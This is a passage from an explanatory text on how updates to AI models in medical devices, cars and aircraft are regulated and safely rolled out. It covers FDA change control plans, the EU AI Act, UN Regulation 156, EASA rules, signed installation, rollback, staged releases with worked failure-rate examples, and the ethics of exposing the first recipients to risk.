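Few makers use such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, so the two studies probably selected devices or recognised plans differently. The consultancy Innolitics counted 12 authorisations that mentioned a plan in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances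 and De Novos*).

### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

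For systems that continue to learn in service, the same article exempts changes that the maker fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) has a similar effect for models that developers retrain themselves, because it excludes planned changes.

The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical-device law. A maker may therefore have to assess the same update under two tests. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment.

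These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act mostly affects cars and aircraft indirectly, by requiring future rules for those industries to take its requirements into account.

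### Cars and aircraft

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs vehicle software updates in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it. An authority first certifies the carmaker's system for managing updates. The carmaker then checks whether each update alters the vehicle's approval documents, makes earlier test results inapplicable or changes a function in a way that affects the approval. If so, the carmaker must have the approval extended or get a new one. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the safety regulator, NHTSA, can intervene through recalls.

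The second check is hard for a neural network because retraining a lane detector can change its output on any road. The regulation covers vehicle software in general and gives no method for deciding how much of the old evidence still applies.

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened control of over-the-air car updates in a joint notice on connected cars. Carmakers must file an update with the ministry before releasing it, and need approval if it alters approved technical parameters or automated driving functions. They may not use updates to conceal defects. These rules let the authorities see even small changes, but also slow down frequent updates.

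Europe's aviation certification rules, Part 21, divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and an approved design organisation may approve it. Major changes normally need EASA's approval. A retrained runway model would probably count as major, since it could alter the guidance close to the ground.

EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, would add detailed specifications based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA intends them first for the areas of aviation that the Act names, and possibly for others later. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still called this a proposal and listed configuration control, meaning a reliable record of which version is installed where, as part of the evidence for an AI system. EASA planned to consolidate its concept paper after the consultation. For now, the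 makers of the runway model would have to agree with EASA on how to treat each retraining.

### Authorising changes in advance or reviewing each one

The main argument for authorising updates in advance is that delay can also cause harm. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that repeated applications could keep useful improvements from patients. Innolitics found that the FDA's usual type of review took a median of 170.5 days from application to decision in the second quarter of 2026.

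Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft makes 2,000 landings a day, and reviewing the updated runway model takes 170 days. As in the earlier example of repainted runways, the old version fails in 2 landings in 10,000. The new version probably fails in 0.5 in 10,000, but has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault that would raise its failure rate to 50 in 10,000. Suppose also that the review would catch this fault, and that without a review the makers would notice it after 30 days and restore the old version.

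| | Expected failures in 170 days |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version during the review | 68 |
| Install the new version at once | 34 |

Installing the update at once causes fewer failures on average, as long as the makers would notice a serious fault within about 100 days. But it also carries a 5 per cent chance of 300 failures in the first month. If the aircraft's other defences caught 99 per cent of those, about three would still lead to the hazard.

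The case for fresh review is that evidence about one version may not hold for the next. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* makes this point about surgical models. Under a plan, the maker also judges its own results, and the regulator may see the details only at an inspection. A plan can require only tests that somebody thought of beforehand. Waymo's change to its prediction software might have passed any test that did not include a stopped school bus.

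The case for advance authorisation is strongest when the maker will repeat the change and a test can detect the harm it might cause. Retraining the runway model on more daylight images could meet both conditions. Extending the model to snow changes its operating domain, so a pass mark written for daylight would be a poor substitute for a review. Even a change within an authorised plan needs controlled validation, as *AEGIS* notes in proposing a system for managing changes to medical AI.

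### Installing the new version

The aircraft must first check that the file came from the makers. The makers add a *digital signature* created with a secret key, and the aircraft checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Any change to the file makes the signature invalid. A checksum would not be enough, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one.

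Old versions have valid signatures too, so an attacker could try to install one with a known fault. The aircraft should refuse older versions unless the makers have signed a separate order to go back. A valid signature also doesn't show that the model works. If someone tampers with the model before the makers sign it, every aircraft will accept it.

The aircraft next checks that the update suits its hardware. A fleet with two types of processor and three types of camera could have six combinations, and the makers need a tested version for each. They can check their records before sending the update, but the aircraft should check again, because a mechanic may have replaced a camera since the last report. The model, its monitor thresholds and any corrections in the flight software should also change together. Otherwise, an aircraft that loses power during the update could start with the new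 model and the old thresholds, which nobody has tested together.

The unit must be in a safe state before installation starts. UNECE requires carmakers to ensure that nobody can drive the car during an update if driving would be unsafe. Carmakers must also tell the user beforehand how long the update will take and which functions will be unavailable. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, adds that the car needs enough power for the update, which should include enough to undo it. For the runway model, the simplest rule is to install updates only on a parked aircraft with external power.

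There may be no convenient time to stop a patient monitor in intensive care. If the monitor has two independent channels, staff can update the standby channel while the other watches the patient, test it, and then switch over. The first channel keeps the old version until the new one has worked reliably in use. The patient has no backup channel while the standby is being updated, so a second monitor should be within reach.

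After loading the file, the unit recalculates the checksum from its own memory and runs known-answer tests. The FDA also asks makers how they will verify critical safety features, such as alarms, after an update. The unit should also go through a complete shutdown and restart, because Tesla's false-braking fault appeared only when the car woke from sleep. The unit then reports its version to the makers, who should treat any unit that sends no report as unconfirmed.

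### A tested way back

An update can fail during installation or turn out to be bad weeks later. To recover from a failed installation, the unit can keep both versions in separate parts of its memory and mark the new one as provisional. If the new version fails its self-tests, a small start-up program loads the old one. The testing company UL says a unit must return to its previous state when an update fails or is interrupted.

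Returning to the old version is harder once the new one has been in service for weeks. The new version may have stored settings in a format that the old one cannot read, or a mechanic may have fitted a camera that only the new one supports. The makers should therefore practise going back to the old version on real units that have used the new one for a while.

The old version must also still be safe to use. If the makers updated the runway model because several airports had repainted their runways, an aircraft that goes back to the old version would need to disable the guidance at those airports. The makers should decide before the release which events will trigger a return to the old version and who can order it, because arguing about this after the first failures would delay the return.

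### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release gives the update to a few units first and to more only if those work well. Suppose each aircraft in a stage makes 10 landings over five days without a failure. The table counts only the landings in that stage. The last two columns give the chance of seeing at least one failure, first if the new version has a serious fault and then if it is merely no better than the old one at the repainted airports.

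| Aircraft | Landings | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing a failure at 50 in 10,000 | At 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 149 in 10,000 | 63% | 4% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 15 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | nearly 100% | 86% |

Early stages are useful for revealing serious faults while few aircraft are exposed. With the serious fault, the first 20 aircraft would have about one failure among them in five days, while the whole fleet would have about ten a day.

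A staged release cannot replace testing beforehand because it is a poor way to confirm that a model meets a strict requirement. Even after the whole fleet has completed 10,000 landings without a failure, the true failure rate could be 3 in 10,000, three times the runway model's limit. Confirming that the model meets the limit would take about 30,000 landings without a failure, or 15 days of service.

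These figures assume that the landings are independent. If a fault occurs only in aircraft where the update was badly installed, and occurs on every landing, ten landings by one aircraft reveal no more than one landing would. The 1,000 aircraft then count as 1,000 trials, which can show only that the share of faulty aircraft is below about 3 in 1,000. Landings that all took place in a clear week in July provide little evidence about snow. Waymo's cars encountered school buses because its release was in wide use during the school term. A trial that ended in the summer holidays could have missed the school-bus fault completely.

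The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If the monitors and pilots detect only half the failures, 10,000 landings without a reported failure put an upper limit of about 6 in 10,000 on the true rate.

The makers can improve the evidence by choosing the first aircraft to update at random from each climate, operator and hardware type, then comparing them with aircraft still running the old version in the same weeks. Without that comparison, a period of low sun could make a good update look bad.

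The makers also need a rule for when to halt the release. Halting at the first failure would often block good updates. Over 10,000 landings, a version that fails in only 0.5 per 10,000 has a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once. A rule that halts the release after two failures in the 2,000 landings of the second stage would wrongly stop that version about once in 200 releases, but would almost always stop one with the serious fault. They should still investigate a single failure, since its cause may be obvious.

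### Several versions in service

During a staged release, pilots may fly the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. If the two versions are weak in different conditions, the cockpit should show which one is installed. Every version also needs current evidence for every type of hardware it runs on, so three versions on six hardware combinations would give 18 configurations to support.

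For cars, UN Regulation 156 provides for an identification number that links the installed software to its approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended regulation can be read as requiring such a number for every approval that the carmaker assesses when updating cars already on the road. The number identifies the approved software but not the camera fitted to the unit.

The problem becomes permanent when hospitals keep their own local versions of a model. The FDA allows plans that give hospitals different changes, if the maker explains which local conditions justify them. Hospitals can tune Epic's sepsis model in a similar way. The error rate at one hospital is then less useful for predicting the rates at others, and a correction meant for all of them may need testing on many local versions.

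Installing one version everywhere is simpler, but identical units can fail together. Suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that disables the guidance on all aircraft using it. The table compares one version on all 1,000 aircraft with two versions on 500 each, assuming the two versions' faults are independent.

| | One version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 1,000 aircraft lose guidance | 1% | 0.01% |
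| Chance that exactly 500 lose guidance | 0 | 1.98% |
| Average number affected per year | 10 | 10 |

Running two versions across the fleet makes a complete loss much rarer but doesn't reduce the average loss. This would matter if hundreds of aircraft had to abandon their landings at once and compete for the same airspace. But two versions of one model share training data and much of their design, so their faults are unlikely to be independent. It would also be hard to justify keeping a version with a known fault in service just for diversity. The makers could gain more by keeping the satellite fallback separate from the model.

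### Risks to the first recipients

Updating some aircraft first exposes them to a risk, mainly for the benefit of the others. In the example, the new version's expected failure rate before release is about 3.0 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 for the old one, so the first 20 aircraft have a higher expected failure rate than if they had been updated later.

If the first group completes 200 landings without a failure, the chance of the serious fault falls from 5 to about 1.9 per cent. The next group, which benefits from the risk the first group took, then has an expected failure rate of about 1.4 in 10,000, lower than with the old version.

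Makers should at least tell the first operators to receive an update that they are first, and let them refuse it. The FDA asks device makers whether users can read about an update before installing it, or opt out. But the user is often a hospital or an airline, and the patient or passenger may never hear of the update. Tesla sent its faulty release to drivers who had signed up to test new features, but the people in the cars behind them had not agreed to take part.

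The makers could reduce the risk by allowing the guidance, for the first 200 landings, only when the pilot can see the runway and has agreed to take over at the first disagreement. They would learn less about difficult conditions, so they would have to lift the restriction gradually and count the landings in each condition separately.

The makers also need a defensible reason for the order of release. Choosing operators at random spreads the risk fairly and gives better evidence than starting with the hospitals or airlines that have the least power to object. If the old version is causing serious harm, the operators updated last may bear the greater risk. The makers could then give the update first to the operators most exposed to the old fault, such as those that fly to the repainted airports every day.
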